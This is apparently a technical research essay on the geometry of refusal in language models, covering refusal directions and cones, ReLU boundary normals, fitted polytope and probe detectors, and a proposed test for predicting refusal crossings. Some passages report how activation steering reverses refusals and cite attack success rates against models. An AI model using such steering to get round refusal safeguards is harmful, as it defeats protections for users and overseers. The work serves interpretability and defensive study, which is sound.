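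Two of the probes were almost equally accurate, at 88.9% and 89.4%. Pushing activations along the first by about 0.9 times their typical length produced a refusing opener in 41% of held-out cases, compared with 92% for the second. The first probe had the least causal effect of all six directions, though it separated the two groups about as well as any.

Even with a refusing opener, only about a third of the altered replies ended as refusals according to a judge, and the rest went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to start with a refusing word gave a similar rate. These directions therefore move the first-token margin much more reliably than they change the whole reply.

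*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with safety refusals, using 213 matched sets of four prompts in six models. At every layer, the activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than the activations for the matched control prompts were. Shared prompt templates therefore can't explain a similarity between the two refusal directions.

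### What region normals imply about directions

In a ReLU network, the score inside region $\omega$ is $a_\omega \cdot h + b_\omega$, and $a_\omega$ is the normal of any piece of the boundary there. Moving a distance $t$ along a unit vector $r$ changes the score by $t\,(a_\omega \cdot r)$ until the activation leaves the region. For a longer path, the changes add up:

$$s(h + Tr) - s(h) = \sum_\omega t_\omega\,(a_\omega \cdot r)$$

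where $t_\omega$ is the distance travelled in region $\omega$ and the $t_\omega$ add up to $T$.

"Refusal is a single direction" could mean that the boundary is one hyperplane perpendicular to $r$. This requires the normals of all its pieces to point along $r$, and the offsets to be equal once the normals are scaled to length one. It could also mean only that pushing activations along $r$ eventually leads to refusal. This requires the positive terms in the sum to outweigh the negative ones, so the normals can make a large angle with $r$. Arditi and colleagues' experiments support the second, much weaker meaning.

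In the two-gate network from earlier, with score $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$, moving any answered point far enough along (1, 1) leads to refusal, but a point's component in that direction doesn't determine whether the network refuses it. The boundary has two corners and three pieces, with normals (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The average of these normals points along (1, 1) and has a cosine of 0.71 with each outer normal. The points (0.25, 0.25) and (2, −1.5) have the same component along (1, 1), but their scores are −0.5 and 1, so the network answers the first and refuses the second. A similar mismatch could explain part of the gap that Marshall and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B.

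A single direction and the difference-of-means method for finding it would both fail for some refusal boundaries. For example, the score $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1) - 1$ is positive when $x_1$ is above 1 or below −1, so the normals to the two parts of the boundary point in opposite directions. If the refused examples were split evenly between −2 and 2 and the answered ones were at 0, the difference of means would be zero. The success of difference-of-means vectors in 13 models suggests that their refusal boundaries don't have this shape near ordinary requests.

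### How a cone can follow from the normals

The directions that never lower the score, whatever the starting point, are those that satisfy

$$a_\omega \cdot r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every region } \omega$$

Each condition is a linear inequality on $r$, so together they define a polyhedral cone, called the dual cone of the normals. In the two-gate network, the conditions reduce to $r_1 \ge 0$ and $r_2 \ge 0$. The cone consists of all non-negative combinations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and moving far enough along any nonzero vector in it leads to refusal.

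This resembles a refusal cone, but it is only an illustration. No study has shown that the cones measured in language models arise from the normals of a bent boundary. The measured cones also had to pass tests in which researchers removed a direction at every layer, while the formula above describes additions at one layer.

The vectors that span a cone like this can differ from the boundary's normals, though in the example they coincide with the two outer ones. If a network had only the normals (1, 0) and (1, 1), their non-negative combinations would fill a 45-degree wedge, while the directions that never lower the score would fill a 135-degree wedge. So we couldn't tell from a refusal cone alone which way each piece of the boundary faces.

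### A flat boundary can produce the same findings

A single hyperplane with unit normal $a$ also has a cone of directions that never lower the score. It contains every $r$ with $a \cdot r \ge 0$, which is half of all directions. The cone includes sets of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $a$, and every nonzero, non-negative combination of these vectors raises the score. A flat boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions could therefore have a refusal cone with five dimensions, or many more.

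However, the individual vectors get weaker as their number $N$ grows. The squares of their cosines with $a$ can't add up to more than one, so at least one cosine must be $1/\sqrt{N}$ or less. For five vectors that is 0.45, so reaching the boundary along the weakest takes a push at least 2.2 times as long as along the normal. The effect of removing a single vector shrinks faster. If an activation's component in the cone's span points along $a$, removing one of five evenly placed vectors lowers the score by only a fifth as much as removing $a$.

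Wollschläger and colleagues saw a similar decline, with their weakest samples getting worse as the dimension rose. They note that the basis vectors at the edges of the cone tend to degrade first. In the flat case, too, the evenly placed basis vectors are the weakest members of the cone. Several mechanisms could explain these observations, but explaining them doesn't require more than one hyperplane. Nor does explaining the larger effect of removing several directions together, since each removal can take away part of the same affine score.

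A flat boundary can reproduce much of the pattern that Joad and colleagues found. Suppose the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, with answered requests at (0, 0), one refused category at (1.5, 0) and another at (0, 1.5). The two difference-of-means directions are perpendicular, and adding either vector to an answered request causes refusal. Removing the first direction reverses the refusal of the first category but not the second, while removing the pooled direction, (1, 1), reverses both. The directions differ because the two refused categories are in different places, even though the boundary is a single straight line.

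*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a related argument about steering in general. To a first approximation, two vectors have the same effect on the output if later layers remove the difference between them. The approximation is exact inside a region of a ReLU network. For a single score with normal $a_\omega$, a push has the same effect on the score after any vector perpendicular to $a_\omega$ is added to it. In an 896-dimensional residual stream, such as that of Qwen2-0.5B, these perpendicular vectors span 895 dimensions. Several different refusal directions could therefore all work because each has a component along the same normal.

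Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, but not refusal. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length one to a steering vector changed the results little, with average effect sizes of about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. This test is fairly easy to pass because a short random vector in thousands of dimensions rarely has much effect on any one trait. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32. The effects differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations, but similar results from vectors more than 120 degrees apart could mean that neither had much effect.

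### A rough check at the last layer

The experiments on Qwen3-1.7B allow a numerical check of the link between normals and directions. If the boundary is flat and $\theta$ is the angle between a unit vector $r$ and the normal, the push needed to reach the boundary from an answered activation $h$ is

$$T = \frac{|s(h)|}{\|a\|\cos\theta}$$

The study applied its pushes just before the final normalisation. There, the boundary between one refusing opener and one competing token is a single hyperplane, as explained earlier. The vector optimised to make refusing openers more likely should point roughly along the hyperplane's normal, so it can stand in for $a$.

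The optimised vector has a cosine of 0.64 with the dictionary entry and 0.22 with the more effective of the two probes. The formula therefore predicts that the dictionary entry needs a push about 1.6 times as long as the optimised vector's, and the probe one about 4.5 times as long. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, half of 201 held-out cases had a refusing opener when the push was about 0.11 times the typical activation length for the optimised vector, 0.16 for the dictionary entry and 0.51 for the probe. These lengths are interpolated between the paper's rates, and the last two are about 1.5 and 4.7 times the first.

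The interpolation is coarse and involved several openers and competitors, so the full boundary may have more than one face. Still, the agreement suggests that the directions differ in causal effect mostly because they make different angles with a nearly common normal. The six recovered directions could then differ widely even if the boundary is nearly flat.

### Basins and normals along the refusal direction

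Finlayson and colleagues connect the refusal direction to larger regions of activation space. They measured how much a block of layers stretches the space around each activation, and they call an area of low stretching a basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found a second basin along the refusal direction for many activations. Activations from a refusal fell in one basin and those from a helpful answer in the other.

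Moving only the first activation of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusing basin made the model refuse, and the activations that followed tended to stay there. This is causal evidence that one displacement can start a refusal. However, the example uses activations from the reply, while the default refusal score applies to the end of the prompt. Also, the ridge between two basins marks where the output changes quickly, and the refusal score need not be zero there.

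Measuring the boundary's normals would be more informative than collecting more refusal directions. In a real transformer, the gradient of the refusal score at a boundary crossing corresponds to $a_\omega$. One could use line search to find crossings for several categories of refusal, then compare the gradients there. If the boundary is flat, the gradients will point the same way even when the categories' mean differences are perpendicular. If it bends as in the two-gate network, some pairs of gradients will have cosines of 0.71 or zero.

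Each prompt has its own boundary, so gradients from different prompts could differ for that reason alone. Comparing gradients at several crossings of one prompt's boundary would avoid this problem, provided the crossings are close to real activations. No one appears to have published this comparison for refusal.

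## Comparing exact, fitted and single-hyperplane boundaries

An exact refusal boundary takes a lot of computation, so it is worth finding only if it predicts or explains refusals better than a boundary that takes less. The simplest alternative is the single hyperplane of a linear probe. Researchers have also fitted boundaries with several flat sides, or with many small cells, without analysing the model's gates. Their results give some idea of how much the extra flexibility helps, although most are based on labels of safe and unsafe text rather than records of what the model refused.

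### Learning several facets from labels

To build the Safety Polytope, Chen and colleagues first pass an activation $h$ through a layer of 16,384 ReLU units, which they call a concept encoder. This gives a feature vector $f = \text{ReLU}(Eh + e)$. A text counts as safe if its features satisfy all of $K$ linear inequalities, $\varphi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{safe}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\kappa + \varphi_k \cdot f - \xi_k\right]_+ \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \left[\kappa - \varphi_z \cdot f + \xi_z\right]_+$$

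where $[u]_+ = \max(0, u)$, plus penalties that keep the features sparse and the weights small. A safe example adds nothing to the loss if it satisfies every inequality by a margin of $\kappa$. An unsafe example only has to violate one, that of its assigned facet $z$. Each unsafe example starts with the facet it violates most, and the algorithm then moves some examples at random to other facets they violate, so that a few facets don't end up with all of them.

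Detection consists of checking the inequalities. If one fails, the text is outside the polytope, and the failed inequality identifies the facet it crossed. Correction happens while the model is writing. When an activation $h$ falls outside the polytope, the method looks for the closest activation inside it:

$$\min_{h'} \|h - h'\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi_k \cdot f(h') \le \xi_k \ \text{ for all } k$$

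The model then continues from $h'$. In practice, 100 gradient steps give an approximate solution.

Chen and colleagues tested the correction on three models against nine methods of getting a model to produce harmful replies. They also trained an MLP of about the same size to classify the same activations, and used it for correction in the same way. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on held-out activations and the average success rate of the nine attacks, all in per cent:

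| Model | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, MLP | Attacks, no correction | Attacks, polytope | Attacks, MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 91.2 | 97.3 | 12.9 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8 | 92.9 | 55.8 | 3.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0 | 87.6 | 27.6 | 11.8 | 16.4 |

The MLP was a better classifier than the polytope in all three models but less useful for correction, another example of the gap between decoding and causal effect. The polytope's correction changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 0.1 points.

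Nearly all of Qwen2's remaining 11.8% attack success rate comes from a single attack that always succeeded, and the other eight averaged under 1%. Ministral often wrote incoherent text when corrected under attack, so part of its improvement may come from broken replies. Its polytope also seems to have flagged many harmless inputs. When the researchers made the model output "Sorry" at every activation outside the polytope, instead of correcting the activation, Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU questions are harmless, so the boundary is in the wrong place for many ordinary inputs, even if a gentle correction hides the error.

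On BeaverTails, a collection of question-and-answer pairs covering 14 categories of harm, accuracy on Llama2's activations was 81.2% with one facet, 82.2% with the full polytope and 83.9% with an MLP. The full polytope's gain over one facet was 2.0 points for Ministral and 0.8 for Qwen2, and the MLP was the most accurate for all three models. Accuracy stopped improving at around 30 facets, and many facets rarely became active in training.

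Even the one-facet version uses the concept encoder, so it isn't a linear probe on activations. Its surface, $\varphi \cdot \text{ReLU}(Eh + e) = \xi$, is the boundary of a ReLU network with 16,384 gates and can bend wherever it crosses a gate's hyperplane. A polytope with 30 facets in feature space could therefore have a different number of flat pieces in activation space, and its safe set there need not be convex. The small gain from 1 facet to 30 doesn't show how either version would compare with a single hyperplane in activation space.

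To see what the facets had learned, Chen and colleagues also measured the mutual information between each facet's violations and the BeaverTails categories, which the polytope had not seen during training. Without the concept encoder, one facet was strongly associated with eight categories. With it, strong associations were more often isolated. Masking words in texts from one category showed that one facet responded most to bullying and another to kidnapping. The researchers scaled each category so that its best facet scored 1, so a high score doesn't mean that the facet detects the category well. The names describe the texts, not the model's reasons for refusing.

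Flat facets aren't essential to the approach. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses neural networks to learn nonlinear safety constraints and corrects activations in a similar way.

### Cells built around examples

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divides activation space without using labels. The method goes through a stream of activations, subtracts a fixed centre $\mu$ from each and scales the result to length one. An activation joins the cell of its nearest exemplar if it is within a set distance. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new cell. Distance depends on the angle between vectors, so an activation $h$ is closer to exemplar $e_i$ than to $e_j$ when

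$$(h - \mu) \cdot e_i > (h - \mu) \cdot e_j$$

This is a linear inequality, so each cell is a flat-sided cone with its tip at $\mu$. The cells resemble the power diagram of zero-temperature attention, but their walls come from the data and its order of arrival. The network may behave the same on both sides of a wall.

Rumbelow built such partitions for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B from 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts, using the activation at the final token. At the layers that best separated the two groups, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama had 162 and 161 regions. In both, at least 99% of the harmful prompts were in regions with no benign prompts. Before instruction tuning, that share never rose above 23% in Gemma and 53% in Llama. The harmful and benign prompts came from different datasets, but vocabulary alone can't explain the result, because clustering the prompts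 by their words put only 27% of the harmful ones in clusters with no benign prompts.

These regions match harmfulness much more closely than they match refusal. Gemma refused every prompt in 23 of its 37 wholly harmful regions, and Llama did so in 52 of its 91. Gemma answered 34 harmful prompts, 32 of which were in wholly harmful regions, and Llama answered 78, 75 of which were in such regions. Using the walls around these regions as a refusal boundary would therefore misclassify almost every harmful prompt that the models answered.

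The fully refused regions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both models refused more than 90% of the harmful prompts and many regions would be fully refused by chance. If the answered prompts were scattered at random and every region had the average size, a little over 40% of the regions would be fully refused in each model. The observed shares are 62% and 57%. Real regions vary in size, which raises the share expected by chance, because small regions are more likely to contain only refusals. The regions may therefore identify harmful prompts but provide little further information about refusal.

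As a causal test, Rumbelow moved activations from harmful regions towards benign ones. At one middle layer, this reversed most refusals in both models. At the layers where the regions separated the prompts best, it reversed fewer than a quarter, so good separation at a layer does not mean that refusal can be changed there.

The exact walls also depend on the order in which the data arrive. In tests on general text, Rumbelow rebuilt the partition from reordered data and compared the average directions of matching regions. The most stable fifth of regions had cosines of 0.80 to 0.83, and the least stable fifth had cosines of 0.59 to 0.62. Large, tightly grouped regions were the most reproducible. A count of the faces between refused and answered cells would change with the data order as well as the distance threshold.

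Replacing activations with cell labels also discards information. On a set of text classification tasks, a classifier that used only how often a text's tokens fell into each cell was less accurate than a linear probe on the activations, which is simpler and needs less compute. The classifier reached 82% of the probe's accuracy with 203 cells and 90.5% with 20,295.

A softer version of the same idea replaces cells with overlapping Gaussian clouds. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 to 32,000 clouds, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation. Nearby clouds often share a theme, such as emotions. The clouds differ in shape, so the surface where two are equally likely is generally curved. The clouds describe where activations are common, and the paper does not test them on refusal.

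### What helps at low false-positive rates and on new benchmarks

More direct evidence on flat and many-sided boundaries comes from Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*. They studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, on seven safety benchmarks. At every layer, they computed three margins from the activation at the final prompt token:

- The centroid margin compares the distances to the average safe and average unsafe activation.
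- The neighbourhood margin compares the average cosine distances to the eight nearest safe and eight nearest unsafe training examples.
- The linear-boundary margin is the score of a linear probe.

They then summarised each margin's change across layers with 13 numbers, such as its final value and the share of layers where it was on the unsafe side. A logistic regression on the resulting 39 numbers predicts whether the prompt is unsafe. Like the toxicity features discussed earlier, the method classifies text and doesn't test whether the model refuses it.

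The full Geometry-Lite method had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single-layer probe. The difference is larger at the low false-positive rates that a practical detector needs. With 3% of safe prompts wrongly flagged, Geometry-Lite detected 64.3% of the unsafe ones and the single-layer probe detected 56.4%. With 5% wrongly flagged, they detected 75.0% and 68.6%.

Linear boundaries account for almost all of this gain. A simpler method that combines the linear-boundary scores from every layer, with no centroids or neighbours, detected 64.1% and 74.7% at the same two rates. A prompt's position relative to the boundaries also matters more than its movement between layers. Summaries of position alone had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.900 for summaries of movement towards the unsafe side.

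Performance changed when Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The last two columns below cover the three benchmarks that they had designated as hard in advance, and the final one gives the share of unsafe prompts detected at a 5% false-positive rate:

| Margins used | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, all held-out benchmarks | AUROC, hard held-out benchmarks | Detected, hard held-out benchmarks |
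| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The centroid margin was the weakest on familiar benchmarks and the strongest on the hard new ones. Sim and Park also measured the gap between the safe and unsafe margins, relative to their spread. From training to the hard benchmarks, this separation fell from 2.80 to 0.85 for the linear boundary, but only from 1.05 to 0.96 for the centroid. The linear boundary's drop was mostly the loss of an advantage specific to its training data.

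At each layer, the centroid margin is zero on the hyperplane halfway between the two averages, so its boundary is flat, like the linear one, and the two differ only in how one chooses the hyperplane. The neighbourhood margin's boundary has many flat pieces, because the hyperplane on which the margin is zero changes when the nearest examples change. This boundary did worst on the hard benchmarks, but adding it to the linear boundary raised the AUROC across all seven held-out benchmarks from 0.882 to 0.900. More faces don't guarantee better predictions on unfamiliar prompts when the faces come from individual training examples. Faces that come from the model's weights might carry over better, and a fair test should check whether they do.

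### Designing a fair test

The test must use the same activations for every method, such as those in the default space chosen earlier. A line search on the original model, from the activation $h_0$ of an answered request to the activation $h_1$ of a refused one, gives the observed crossing point, where the model switches from answering to refusing. Each method must predict this point in advance.

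There are four rivals:

- A linear probe, with score $w \cdot h + b$, predicts a crossing between $h_0$ and $h_1$ at
$$\hat{t} = -\frac{w \cdot h_0 + b}{w \cdot (h_1 - h_0)}$$
- A fitted polytope with flat facets in activation space predicts the first point on the line at which any of its inequalities fails.
- A small nonlinear probe, such as an MLP with one hidden layer, predicts the point where its output changes sign.
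- The region-based boundary uses facets computed from the model's weights, through a piecewise-linear copy.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) puts most of these in one framework. It varies the probe's inputs (raw activations or ReLU features) and its number of hyperplanes (one or 16). Changing only one of the two at a time would show whether an improvement comes from the features or from the number of hyperplanes. Its labels are for harmfulness and dishonesty, so a test on refusal would need new labels.

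The region-based boundary's prediction for each test line has to come from a copy built before anyone runs the model on that line, because recomputing the boundary from the original model would only reproduce the model's own answer. The fitted boundaries are at a disadvantage because refused and answered examples don't show where the model switches from one to the other. Each fitted boundary should therefore have a second version that also learns from crossing points on the training lines, which take little compute to find.

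Whole families of prompts have to be held out for testing, because harmfulness probes can fail badly on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that one probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.5% on data like its training set and 29.0% on HarmBench, an unfamiliar set of harmful requests. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the average accuracy of probes for separate kinds of harm fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on unfamiliar data. Matched requests, such as those in XSTest, should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set, as they are in Sim and Park's experiments. Testing on one family is not enough, because results vary widely between families. Sim and Park's method of combining linear boundaries had an AUROC of 0.990 when XSTest was held out and 0.767 when BeaverTails was held out.

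Predicting crossings is a stricter test than ranking prompts, because a misplaced threshold moves every predicted crossing but leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a probe's threshold doesn't carry over from one dataset to another, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A suitable error measure is the distance between the predicted and observed crossings, $|\hat{t} - t^*| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$, together with the share of lines on which a method predicts no crossing.

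In a space with $d$ dimensions, some hyperplane passes through any $d$ points, so a good fit on training lines is no evidence that the boundary is flat when there are $d$ or fewer crossing points. The residual stream of Qwen2-0.5B has 896 dimensions, and XSTest has only 200 unsafe questions. If each question gave one crossing point, a single hyperplane could pass through all 200 points however much the boundary bends. A poor prediction on test lines doesn't prove that the boundary bends, because there may be too little data to find the right hyperplane.

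Working on a plane through one answered and two refused activations avoids this. A flat boundary appears there as a straight line, so three crossing points that don't lie on one line reveal a bend. A line search is precise enough to detect a slight bend in nearly any smooth boundary, so a bend should count only if it changes the predicted crossing by more than, say, the distance between the activations of two harmless rewordings of the same request.

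### The test on a two-gate network

In one example of the comparison, the network's score is $s = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$ and the linear probe's boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the point at fraction $t$ is $(t, t)$, where the network's score is $2t - 1$. The network's boundary and the probe's both cross this line at $t = 1/2$.

On the line from (−1, 0) to (−1, 2), the point is $(-1, 2t)$. The first gate is off, so the score is again $2t - 1$ and the network still crosses the boundary halfway. The probe adds both inputs, including the −1, so it reaches its threshold only at the end, where $-1 + 2t = 1$. Its error is half the line, a distance of 1.

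These two lines don't rule out every flat boundary. The hyperplane $x_1 + 3x_2 = 2$ passes through both crossing points, (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), and would get a perfect score. A third line, from (0, −1) to (2, −1), exposes it. The entries are the fractions at which each boundary crosses the line:

| Line | Network | Probe $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ | Probe $x_1 + 3x_2 = 2$ | Fitted polytope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
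| (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) to (−1, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, −1) to (2, −1) | 0.5 | 1 | None | 0.5 |

The polytope in the last column has the facets $x_1 \le 1$, $x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. These describe the network's answered set exactly, so a fitting procedure that found them would tie with the region-based boundary on every line. A nonlinear probe with two ReLU units could do the same.

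The network's boundary crosses all three lines in the table at 0.5, so always guessing the midpoint would give the right answer every time. A real test could have the same flaw. Using lines of different lengths fixes this. If the second line continued to (−1, 4), the network's boundary would cross it at 0.25 and the probe $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ would cross it at 0.5. A real test should also include the average training crossing as a baseline, because a probe whose hyperplane lies midway between two clusters may do little more than predict the midpoint.

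A polytope fitted around the answered points fails on other networks, such as the earlier example $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$, whose answered set isn't convex. The nonlinear probe isn't restricted to convex sets. Fitting the polytope around the refused points would work for this network, because they satisfy $x_1 > 1$ and $x_1 - x_2 > 1$, so a fair comparison should try fitting it around each set.

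### Interpreting the results

No one appears to have run this comparison on refusal. The main possible outcomes would have quite different meanings:

| Result on held-out families | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| An ordinary linear probe predicts crossings as well as any rival | The boundary is nearly flat along the tested lines, and regions don't improve prediction there |
| An ordinary linear probe does badly, but one trained on crossing points does well | The boundary is nearly flat, but ordinary labels put the hyperplane in the wrong place |
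| The polytope or nonlinear probe matches the region-based boundary, and both linear probes do worse | The boundary probably bends, but examples are enough to learn its shape |
| The region-based boundary does best | The weights contain useful information that the fitted boundaries missed |
| The region-based boundary does worst | The copy is inaccurate, which says little about the original boundary's shape |

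If the region-based boundary does best, its advantage could come from its shape or from context. Each request has its own boundary in the default space, and a piecewise-linear copy can take this into account, while a single probe for all requests can't. To separate the two explanations, one can draw several lines from each answered request and fit a separate linear probe to some of the points where they cross the boundary. If these probes predict the remaining crossings, each request's boundary is nearly flat and only its position or angle changes with the context.

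The advantage of the nonlinear probe may also depend on the property being probed. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) compared how well a small MLP and several linear probes could tell correct answers from incorrect ones in three models with two to three billion parameters. The MLP was better at every layer from the tenth onwards. This shows that a linear probe can miss useful information in activations, but not that it does so for refusal.

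The comparison should also account for compute. The line search that provides the correct answer takes about 20 partial runs of the model, so a region-based method that takes hours to predict the same number has no practical value for locating one crossing, even if it is perfectly accurate. To be useful, it would need to predict many crossings from one computation, or explain them.

### What explanation could add when predictions tie

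In the two-gate example, the fitted polytope predicts every crossing correctly, but it contains no gates. The region-based description shows why the linear probe fails on the line from (−1, 0) to (−1, 2). The first gate is off throughout, so its input of −1 never lowers the score. Forcing that gate to pass its input on changes the score to $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$ and moves the crossing from 0.5 to 1, where the probe had predicted it, so this gate accounts for the probe's entire error on this line.

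This explanation makes a prediction that the fitted boundaries can't. Suppose a change to a gate alters the refusal score near the crossing by $\Delta s$, and the score is rising along the line at a rate of $s'$. The crossing should then move by about

$$\Delta t \approx -\frac{\Delta s}{s'}$$

In the example, $\Delta s = -1$ and $s' = 2$, which gives the correct shift of 0.5. In a language model, one could select a few gates from the region-based description, predict how far holding each one fixed would move the crossing, and check the predictions with the gate-holding test described earlier. Random gates of similar strength would be the control. If the predictions were accurate, the geometry would explain something about the refusal even if a linear probe predicted the original crossing equally well.

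The explanation also has to be short enough to use. One way to measure its length is to count the fewest gates that together reproduce, say, 90% of the difference between the linear probe's crossing and the real one. Ten gates with clear meanings would usefully explain why a hyperplane fails on that request, but an explanation that needed 10,000 could be no easier to understand than the model, even if it described each gate accurately.
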